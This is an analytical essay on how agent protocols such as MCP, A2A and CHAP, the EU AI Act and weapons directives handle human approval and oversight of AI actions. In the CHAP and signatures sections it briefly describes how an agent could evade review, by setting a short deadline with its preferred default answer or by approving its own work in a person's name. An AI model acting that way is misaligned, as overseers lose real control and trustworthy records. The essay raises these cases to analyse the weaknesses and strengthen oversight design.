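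Both lead maintainers nevertheless work for Anthropic, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) lists other maintainers from AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI. If someone proposed changing "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" to a MUST, several voters would work for companies whose products might have to change. They would also know better than most people what the change would break. When AWS's Clare Liguori became a core maintainer, Model Context Protocol (2026) expected her experience to keep the specification "grounded in what client implementers actually need", but the users who answer a client's prompts may have different needs.

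The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025. Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that the maintainers keep full control of technical direction. The move to the foundation therefore didn't change who can add a field to the protocol.

In a March 2026 copy of the governance text for Agent2Agent (A2A), eight companies hold the steering committee's seats: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. A meeting needs four members, and a majority of those present decides most matters, so three companies could in principle approve a new field. The text describes this as an arrangement for the start-up period, and the committee chooses what replaces it.

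In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's 150 or more partner organisations, some of them direct competitors, will cooperate only if none of them controls the standard. That is a good argument for shared governance, but shared governance mainly protects companies from one another. It does less for users when the companies' interests align, such as on whether to interrupt people less often.

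The Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool annotations has a similar membership. Its charter lists eight people: three from GitHub, two from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and one each from OpenAI, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. Nordstrom, a retailer, is the only employer on the list that isn't mainly a technology company. One of the group's open questions is how annotations should relate to human-in-the-loop requirements.

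The investment institutions that were FIX's customers helped write it, which may be partly why an order had a field for their handling instructions. The newer groups don't seem to include anyone in a comparable position. A nurse whose hospital uses an agent, or a shopper whose payment fails during a restart, could comment on a public proposal, but only if they knew it existed.

### Whether a standard works as a rule

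In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software regulates behaviour much as law does, by making some actions easy and others impossible. People can break a trespass law by climbing a fence and risking a fine, but a locked gate keeps most of them out. Similarly, A2A has no message for withdrawing an approval, which constrains an engineer who changes their mind, whatever the company's policy allows.

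Laura DeNardis's *Protocol Politics* (2009), a study of IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, describes a case closer to message fields. One early method of forming an IPv6 address included a number unique to the device's hardware, which could have let others follow a laptop from one network to another. Engineers recognised the problem and designed an alternative with changing addresses. A technical group thus settled a privacy question by deciding what an address would contain.

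The usual reply is that nobody has to use an open, voluntary standard. Companies can refuse it, extend it or write another. Cboe operates without FIX's handling instruction, and AP2 adds the shopper's signature that A2A lacks. A standard also has less force than Lessig's code because somebody has to implement it, and an MCP client that ignores a requirement marked MUST will still run.

This reply works well for companies and large buyers. It is much weaker for the guard at the screen, whose employer chose the system, or for a user whose bank offers only one agent. Refusing a standard also becomes harder as more products adopt it. IBM's own protocol for communication between agents merged into A2A in August 2025, and a company that started a rival now would have to persuade its partners to support it alongside A2A.

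### Article 14, clause by clause

A law could require what a voluntary standard leaves out. The broadest such provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Its first paragraph requires providers to design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). A human-machine interface is the screen and controls, whereas the standards discussed here govern messages between machines, which limit what the screen can show.

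The second paragraph states the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Experiments on approval prompts make it easy to foresee a reviewer clicking "approve" without reading, though a court might not call that misuse.

The third paragraph matches oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider may build the measures in, specify measures for the organisation that uses the system, or both. For example, one provider might include a state that waits for approval, while another might tell customers to have staff check each action. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, and the fifth adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist.

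| Duty | What a message could carry | What it couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Expected error rates, faults, changes to thresholds | Whether the overseer knows what they mean |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Evidence against the system's conclusion | Whether the overseer looks at it |
| Interpret the output correctly | A confidence value with a defined meaning, and the evidence behind it | Whether the value is accurate |
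| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A refusal, an override, a state that waits for either | Whether the overseer has time and the employer's backing |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop command, and confirmation that the component has stopped | Which state is safe at a particular site |
| Have two people confirm a biometric match | Two separate approvals, each with a name | Whether the second person looked independently |

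The duty to allow a safe stop comes closest to an ordinary command. Neither FIX's "pending cancel" nor A2A's request to cancel a task would satisfy this duty, so a provider using either in a high-risk system would have to add its own way to confirm that everything had stopped.

Automation bias is harder to address in a format. A standard could require an alert to include the second most likely class, so the guard would see "person 0.8, deer 0.15". It would take a test to find out whether this made the guard more careful. Article 26 makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for assigning people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.

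The biometric rule comes closest to requiring the missing field. The fifth paragraph of Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's article on logging requires the system's records to identify those people, so some message or database must hold their identities. But the rule covers only this type of system, and EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate.

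### Who has to comply, and when

The Act's duties fall on the companies that provide high-risk systems and the organisations that use them, not on the maintainers of MCP or A2A. Suppose an employer's agent screens job applications and sends rejections through an MCP tool. The provider would have to design the screening so that a recruiter could effectively oversee it, whether through a prompt before each rejection or a review of each batch. The Act can therefore require a check in one product even though MCP only recommends it.

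The Act has less effect on component makers. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. But the Act exempts most free and open-source tools, including many MCP servers, from this requirement. If the developer of such a server mistakenly labels a delete tool as read-only, the provider of the recruitment system has to catch the error.

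Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are outside the Act, so a SAPIENT network used only to defend an air base doesn't have to meet Article 14. The camera on the warehouse fence probably doesn't have to meet it either, because it detects people without identifying them and so is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the delay is 16 months (to 2 December 2027) for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 12 months (to 2 August 2028) for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

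The amendment also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the rules for machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Factory robots should therefore be subject to similar oversight requirements under a different law.

Slow work on technical standards was a main reason for the delay. The Act describes oversight in general terms and leaves the details to European standards. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). They missed the original 2025 deadline for their AI standards.

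That draft may matter more than the wording of Article 14, because it could specify what a log must contain or how a stop command must work. The group drafting it is also slightly broader than SAPIENT's committee. EU law funds consumer groups and trade unions to take part in European standards work, although national standards bodies cast the votes. A union could argue during drafting that a log should show how long a reviewer had for each decision.

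### Controllability and agent identity

An international specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), covers controllability, the ability to intervene in what an AI system is doing. It treats a transfer of control as a process in which the system moves between observable states. Designers have to consider what the transfer requires, such as the time a person needs to take over, and how the system should react if something uncertain happens partway through.

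That would help in a case like MAVLink's handover, where a programmer could mistake an early "accepted" for the final one. But TS 8200 is voluntary and defines no messages. ISO's AI vocabulary also allows the intervening party to be either a person or "another external agent", so a system could be fully controllable by software. The same committee has worked on separate guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105.

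In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for information on how to secure AI agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. In a concept paper that month, its cybersecurity centre asked how companies should identify agents, authorise them and log what they do, and how to link an agent's identity to a person's when a human has to approve something.

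That question is very close to the missing field, and an answer from NIST would probably influence the companies on A2A's committee. But NIST can't make them adopt it, and in the concept paper the agency asks for ideas without proposing a format.

### Human judgment over weapons

For weapons, the best-known national text is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define an appropriate level or require a person to approve every attack. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon could satisfy it even if the weapon selects its target later. This flexibility lets the directive cover both a ship's missile defences and an uncrewed jet, but it gives people who write message formats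 little guidance.

Other clauses are more specific. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes the 2012 version's requirements for the interface. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give "traceable feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. That feedback depends on messages from other parts of the system, so even a clear screen can't show a change to a sensor threshold if no message includes it.

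The directive also contains something like a default. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time its commander intended must end it or seek more operator input. The 2012 version adds that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform may not choose new targets after losing its communications link. If an uncrewed jet lost its link after its pilot had approved an attack on one vehicle, it could not switch to others nearby, but the rule doesn't specify whether it should continue the approved attack.

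According to Puscas, an operator needs an interface that lets them observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. SAPIENT's status reports help operators observe the system, and its tasks and overrides help them direct it. Prediction is harder to support because SAPIENT doesn't cover a component's inner workings.

Puscas also warns against treating "readily understandable" as a call for simplicity. Many of the engineers cited in the study argue that a simple display, such as "person, 0.8", hides complexity from users without reducing it. An expert interviewed for the study described command centres where long quiet periods are broken by sudden events, which are difficult to make sense of "no matter how good the interface is". Puscas blames the misidentification of Iran Air 655 on a poor display more firmly than the evidence allows, and wrongly describes the airliner as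 moving away from the ship when it was getting closer.

People don't always want every decision an interface could offer them. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera" and had little interest in controlling the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers therefore focused on interfaces that removed direct control of all three. The operators lost some control over the aircraft but could concentrate on their job of deciding what to look at.

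An international expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Its 2019 principles state that human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. The group's report that year lists understandable interfaces only as a possible way to reduce risk. A chair's summary in 2020 was more precise and called for commanders or operators to exercise judgement through limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, time and area of movement.

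The group's May 2025 draft, known as the rolling text because the chair revises it as talks proceed, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It again includes limits on target types and on the duration and area of an operation. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

Such limits would be much easier to put into a message than judgement. A mission order could have required fields for the target type, the area and an expiry time, and an aircraft could reject any order that left one out. The order would look the same whether a commander had thought about each value or accepted the ones the planning software filled in.

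## Can oversight be specified at the interface?

A mission order can require a target type, an area and an expiry time, but those fields record only the result of a commander's judgement. Some engineers have tried to put more of the decision into the messages that AI agents exchange. In the internet draft *CHEQ*, Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed that a person confirm an agent's action before it takes effect, using a signed object that MCP or A2A messages could carry. The draft expired in April 2026, and a more detailed proposal appeared that June.

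### Approval, override, abstention and escalation

In the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP), from the company Brightbeam AI, people and agents give each other tasks in a shared workspace (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026). A program called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules, such as who may review a task, and logs every message it accepts.

A reviewer can respond to an agent's work in five ways:

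- Approve it as it stands.
- Override it, by correcting the work and accepting the corrected version.
- Reject it, which ends the task or sends it back for revision.
- Abstain, for example because of a conflict of interest.
- Escalate it, which opens a linked task for somebody else.

Neither "decline" nor "cancel" in MCP suits a user who is the wrong person to decide. CHAP lets such a user abstain, which leaves the work unjudged, and another person can take over the review.

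An override must include a reason and an exact list of changes. The reviewer can also mark whether they changed the agent's decision or only improved its wording. A company could count the two separately, because a company whose reviewers mostly fix wording has a different problem from one whose reviewers mostly reverse decisions.

The log is append-only, so a correction becomes a new entry and the old one stays. Each entry can contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The version 0.3 documentation for Brightbeam AI's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* adds that someone must keep a recent fingerprint where the operator cannot change it. Otherwise the operator could alter an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints.

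Escalation can lose information. It creates a new task whose input is empty unless the sender fills it in, so a supervisor might receive a disputed refund without the customer's letter.

Support for approval is optional in CHAP. The compulsory core has seven operations for joining and leaving a workspace, handling tasks and reading the log. Approving, rejecting and overriding belong to an add-on called the review profile, so a product can meet the protocol's minimal level with no way to approve anything. Brightbeam's own software, however, turns the review profile on by default in new workspaces.

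### A refund in fifteen log entries

Shahid and colleagues include a sample log in which a customer asks for a refund. Its 15 entries amount to these steps:

1. Alice, who works in customer support, assigns the request to an agent. The agent accepts and starts.
2. The agent asks Alice whether the customer should get a refund or a replacement. She chooses a refund.
3. The agent submits a draft reply, with references to the tool calls behind it.
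4. The coordinator asks Alice to review the draft.
5. Alice overrides it, changing the tone and the amount of credit.
6. The coordinator asks a credit board to authorise the credit. Bob and Carol vote yes, and the coordinator closes the vote as approved.
7. The coordinator assigns the payment to a second agent, which reports a transaction number.
8. The coordinator tells Alice that the final reply has gone out.

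An auditor could later find the agent's draft, Alice's changes, her reason and both votes. An A2A task history might contain none of these.

Two steps leave more to the agents than is apparent from the log. CHAP's quick questions, like the one in step 2, can have a deadline and a default answer. In another of the report's samples, the agent that asks the question also sets both. An agent could therefore set a short deadline, make its preferred answer the default, and get that answer without anyone replying.

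In step 7, the evidence of payment is the second agent's own report. CHAP doesn't interpret the content of the work it records, so the company's software would have to check that the agent paid the amount the board approved.

CHAP is still a public draft. Its two main implementations, in TypeScript and Python, pass the same tests, but both come from Brightbeam. The company's page on PyPI, the Python package library, lists adapters for five agent frameworks. This shows that developers could use the protocol fairly easily, but there seem to be no published results from a real deployment. The report's twelve workplace scenarios, including the one about the developer who discovers 31 false alarms, are illustrations. Shahid and colleagues call for pilots and comparative studies.

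AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026) presents CHAP as supporting the human control that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for. Shahid and colleagues are more careful, stating that CHAP alone doesn't make a system compliant.

### Five protocols and six functions

The case for a new protocol depends partly on what the existing ones lack. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five of them in June 2026: MCP; A2A; ACP, for negotiation between agents; ANP, which routes messages across networks of agents; and ERC-8004, which records agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain.

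The paper scored five protocols on six functions that a group of agents would need to govern itself: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, human escalation and audit. Full support for a function earned two points and partial support earned one. No protocol scored more than 2 out of 12. Voting, dissent and human escalation were absent from all five, although the abstract lists only voting and dissent as absent from all of them.

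Kang and Diponegoro's verdict on escalation is surprising, since an MCP server can ask a user for consent and an A2A agent can pause a task until it gets authorization. They define escalation as "conditions and mechanisms for routing decisions to human authority". They dismiss MCP's elicitation as a request for user input because no rule based on confidence or risk triggers it. They don't discuss A2A's "authorization required" state, although the specification's examples include a person's approval before a destructive action.

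| What "human escalation" requires | MCP's elicitation | A2A's authorization state |
|---|---|---|
| A component can hold an action and ask for a decision | Present | Present |
| The standard also defines when the component must ask | Absent | Absent |
| The answer must come from a person with authority | Absent | Absent |

Kang and Diponegoro grade a protocol as partial if it meets part of a definition. Both protocols have a mechanism but no conditions, so "partial" seems fairer than "absent". That change would raise each score from 1 point to 2 and leave the finding about voting and dissent unchanged. "Absent" is right only if the definition requires a trigger or a human answer, though a person relying on either protocol for oversight would have good reason to want both a trigger and a human answer.

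Defining the trigger in a standard has its own risks. In one of Kang and Diponegoro's examples, a group decision goes to a vice-president if the agents' mean confidence is below 0.6. If three agents report a confidence of 0.9 and two report 0.2, the mean is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.62, so the decision doesn't go to the vice-president even though two of the five agents reported low confidence.

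CHAP's default policy recommends escalating any critical task, and any high-priority task with a confidence below 0.6. The policy check only returns a recommendation, and escalating the task takes a separate message. Shahid and colleagues warn that the confidence score comes from the model itself and may not be comparable between models. A standard with a rule based on confidence would therefore have the same problem as the warehouse camera's 0.8.

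### One requirement, written exactly

A narrower requirement avoids the question of when to ask for approval by covering only actions that a company has already decided need it. No component may execute such an action unless an authorized person has approved that same action and the approval is still valid.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different moments, makes this exact:

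□ ∀*x* ( exec(*x*) → ∃*p* [ ¬ended(*p*, *x*) **S** ( approve(*p*, *x*) ∧ auth(*p*, *x*) ) ] )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every moment |
| ∀*x* | For every action *x* that needs approval, including all its details |
| ∃*p* | There is at least one person *p* (programs don't count) |
| →, ∧, ¬ | If … then, and, not |
| exec(*x*) | A component executes *x* at this moment |
| approve(*p*, *x*) | *p* approves *x* at this moment |
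| auth(*p*, *x*) | *p* is entitled to approve *x* at this moment |
| ended(*p*, *x*) | *p*'s latest approval of *x* has expired, or *p* has withdrawn it |
| *A* **S** *B* | "*A* since *B*": *B* was true at some moment up to now, and *A* has been true at every moment after that, including now |

In words, whenever a component executes *x*, a person entitled to approve *x* has approved it, and that approval has not ended. If only one event happens at a time, the approval must come before the action.

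What an approval covers depends on how specifically *x* describes the action. Approving "restart payments-api" doesn't permit "restart payments-db". If *x* were only "restart a service", a single approval would cover every service the company has.

The formula lets a component repeat an approved action until the approval ends. To allow only one restart, the company can expand the definition of "ended" so that the approval also ends once the service has restarted.

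A system that never does anything also satisfies the formula. If nobody answers the request to restart the payment service, the requirement is still met while customers wait at the checkout. A company would need separate rules for how soon someone must answer and what happens if they don't.

### Four message traces

In this example, an engineer may approve a restart of the payment service. At 14:22, the software guarding the service receives an approval for one restart of payments-api, valid until 14:45. A tester could connect that software to a dummy service, send each series of messages and see whether the dummy service restarts.

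| Trace | Approval at 14:22 | Attempted action | Would executing it satisfy the formula? | Can the test catch a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The engineer approves payments-api | Restart payments-api at 14:25 | Yes | Yes, if the software wrongly refuses |
| Different arguments | The engineer approves payments-api | Restart payments-db at 14:25 | No | Yes, if the software restarts it |
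| Expired | The engineer approves payments-api | Restart payments-api at 14:50 | No | Yes, if the software restarts it |
| Scripted | A script approves payments-api in the engineer's name | Restart payments-api at 14:25 | No | No |

The scripted trace breaks the requirement because no person approved anything. But the software receives exactly the same messages as in the correct trace, so it cannot refuse the scripted restart without also refusing the correct one. No test that checks only these messages can tell the two traces apart.

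The test also catches mistakes only in the cases it covers. Software that passes in a laboratory might have a clock running ten minutes slow when a customer installs it. At 14:50 the clock would show 14:40, and the software would accept the expired approval.

A conformance test can require a refusal only if the standard does. A2A has no standard field for the operation or for an approval's expiry, so an agent that accepts the wrong service or a late restart may still conform. MCP only recommends a request fingerprint and a short expiry time, so a server that omits them can also comply. The signed mandates in AP2, the payment protocol, come closer to supporting such a test because they can specify both the purchase and the time limit.

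CHAP meets part of the requirement. An approval can contain a digest of the exact content under review, and the coordinator rejects the approval if the digest doesn't match. But the digest is optional, and the approval message has no expiry field. And the coordinator checks the digest when the approval arrives, but the wrong restart would happen later, at the payment service.

An adapter can fill some of these gaps. PyPI's *chap-ag2* describes one that connects CHAP to AG2, a framework for building agents. The adapter can hold a tool call, check every two seconds for a person's decision, and then run the call with the arguments that person approved or corrected. Because the call is already waiting, an approval has little time to expire before the call runs.

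In the adapter's demonstration, a short script stands in for Alice and lowers a refund from $100 to $50. The log lists the decision under "human:alice@example.org". This isn't a flaw, since a demonstration has to simulate somebody, but a real decision by Alice could produce the same log entry.

The adapter can also record decisions that people made in a company's own software. It marks these entries as recorded by code, but it treats an empty reply as approval. If a workspace requires people to sign their decisions, the adapter will not record any on their behalf.

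Signatures matter even more if the company offers CHAP through MCP, because every CHAP operation, including "approve", then becomes a tool that an AI model can call. The caller fills in the sender's name, so without required signatures, the agent that did the work might be able to approve it as Alice.

### What the messages can't establish

The scripted trace shows one gap between the formula and the messages, and there are several others.

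| What oversight depends on | What the messages can show | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A person answered | The reply uses that person's name | A personal key that signs only after a touch or fingerprint |
| The person understood | Which content the software sent for display | Clearer requests, and test requests that people should refuse |
| The person had time | When the request left and the reply arrived | A limit on requests per reviewer |
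| The report was true | Who sent it, and that nobody altered it | An independent measurement |
| No other path to the action exists | Only the actions that used this interface | Access controls at the service |

A script can produce an ordinary signature, as with MAVLink, but hardware can require a person's touch before it signs. Many security keys have no screen, though, so malicious software could show the engineer "restart payments-api" while asking the key to sign an approval for payments-db. HARP, another proposed protocol for approving agents' actions, lists this kind of deception and the reuse of old approvals among the main risks. A device that displays the request on its own screen would help, but it would slow approval and require more equipment.

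A valid signature doesn't prove that the approval came first either. *Agent Contestability Bindings* (2026), an internet draft about ways to challenge what agents do, states that its own signed records, even when valid, don't by themselves establish that anyone presented them before the action. An engineer could restart the service at 14:25, then sign an approval dated 14:22. The payment service can prevent this by restarting only after it has checked the approval.

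The formula also depends on someone being able to establish who is authorized. Software can check a list of approvers, but a company might have put the wrong person on the list. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority or who is legally responsible.

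Understanding is harder still, since people sometimes approve requests they have barely read. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP cannot defend against a person who approves without reading. Even a careful reader depends on what the software displays. Before version 0.3.5, the AG2 adapter sent reviewers only the text of an agent's message. When the message consisted of a tool call, that text was empty, but approving the message still ran the call. A reviewer could have approved a money transfer without seeing the amount or the recipient.

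Timestamps can show that a reviewer had too little time to assess a request, but not that the reviewer used the time available. If 12 requests reach a reviewer at 14:21 and all 12 approvals arrive by 14:22, the reviewer spent an average of five seconds or less on each. A single reply after ten minutes proves much less, because the reviewer may have spent most of that time on something else.

A genuine approval can also be based on a false report. If the diagnostic agent wrongly reports that the payment service is at fault, the engineer may approve a useless restart, even with a valid signature and plenty of time to decide. Signing the report would identify the agent that made the mistake. To catch the mistake before approving the restart, the engineer would need separate evidence, such as the service's own error count.

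Other paths are easier to deal with, at least in principle, because the company can block them with access controls. But it first has to find them all, including any administrator passwords left in old scripts.

### The end-to-end argument

Computer scientists designing the early internet faced a similar question about where to put checks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued that a network can't provide some functions completely and correctly without help from the applications at the two ends of a connection.

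The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network could check every packet and resend any that arrived damaged, but the file could still come out wrong because of a bad disk, a software error or a crash. The receiving application therefore has to compare the finished file with the original, usually with a checksum. With that check in place, the network doesn't need to be perfectly reliable, although a reasonably reliable one still saves time by reducing retries.

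"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which programmers trusted a network that checked packets on each hop. One of the network's computers occasionally swapped a pair of bytes while copying data in its memory, where the checks didn't apply. Programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source code through that computer. Some of the files were corrupted, and their owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printed listings.

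An approval also has two ends, the person who decides and the component that acts. There may be a client, an orchestrator and a coordinator between them. Each could check the approval correctly, and another program could still change the action afterwards. The payment service should therefore compare the approval with the restart it is about to perform. A check by the orchestrator is still useful because it can stop an obvious mismatch early and spare the engineer a second request.

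The paper also distinguishes between delivering a message and acting on it. A receipt is of limited use because an application usually needs confirmation that the other computer carried out the request. In air traffic control, a logical acknowledgement confirms delivery, and WILCO ("will comply") tells the controller that the pilot will act on the instruction. When an agent returns "approved", it can be unclear which of the two is meant.

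The human end of an interface is harder to check than the machine end. Saltzer, Reed and Clark give the example of a telephone call, in which a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. This works because people on both ends can notice a problem and have time to fix it. An engineer who gets one line of text and an "approve" button has no similar way to check what the agent meant. The interface can let the engineer ask the agent a question without it counting as approval, but the engineer still has to notice that something is unclear.

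### Leaving it to implementers

The end-to-end argument also supports leaving much of human oversight out of a general standard. Unlike the people who write MCP, the people who build a hospital's software know which actions could harm a patient. A rule strict enough for the hospital would be a nuisance almost everywhere else.

Even CHAP leaves most of these choices open. Shahid and colleagues want to let an insurer and a support desk use the same messages with different rules about who reviews what. They argue that a protocol trying to cover every kind of collaborative work would become bloated or suit only one industry. The example with a mean confidence of 0.62 supports this argument, because a fixed threshold in a standard could be wrong for thousands of companies.

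The main drawback is that oversight then depends on which products a customer combines. Suppose 70% of products preserve an optional approval field, and a request passes through three products. If whether each product preserves the field is independent of the others, the field reaches the other end in 0.7³, or about 34%, of such chains. A careful maker can't fix this alone, because the next product may discard the information.

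Customers are also unlikely to notice whether a person or a script gives approval. Two agents may both advertise "human approval" even though one waits for an engineer and the other lets a script answer. As with SAPIENT's fusion nodes, a company could replace one with the other and every message would still conform to the standard. CNAS's case for behavioural standards for uncrewed jets applies here too.

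A standard could deal with much of this by letting each company decide when a person must approve something, while setting strict rules for any message presented as an approval. The message would have to specify the exact action, the approver, an expiry time and whether a person or a program answered. A component that accepts approvals would have to refuse any action other than the approved one, and refuse that one too after the expiry time. In the MCP maintainers' terms, the approval would then be a contract instead of a hint, at least for the parts a machine can check.

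Makers would have to update their products to support this, and a permanent log of named approvers could conflict with employees' privacy. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that an append-only log is hard to reconcile with the European right to have personal data erased, and suggest storing sensitive content elsewhere and keeping only a reference or fingerprint in the log. A weather lookup wouldn't need any of this, because it wouldn't need an approval message.

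Such a rule wouldn't stop agents from working overnight. A company could still let its software approve routine restarts, as long as the approval recorded that a program had given it. A company could also falsify that field, and the payment service couldn't tell. But a customer who found out could point to a specific false statement, which would be much harder if the standard didn't require the field.
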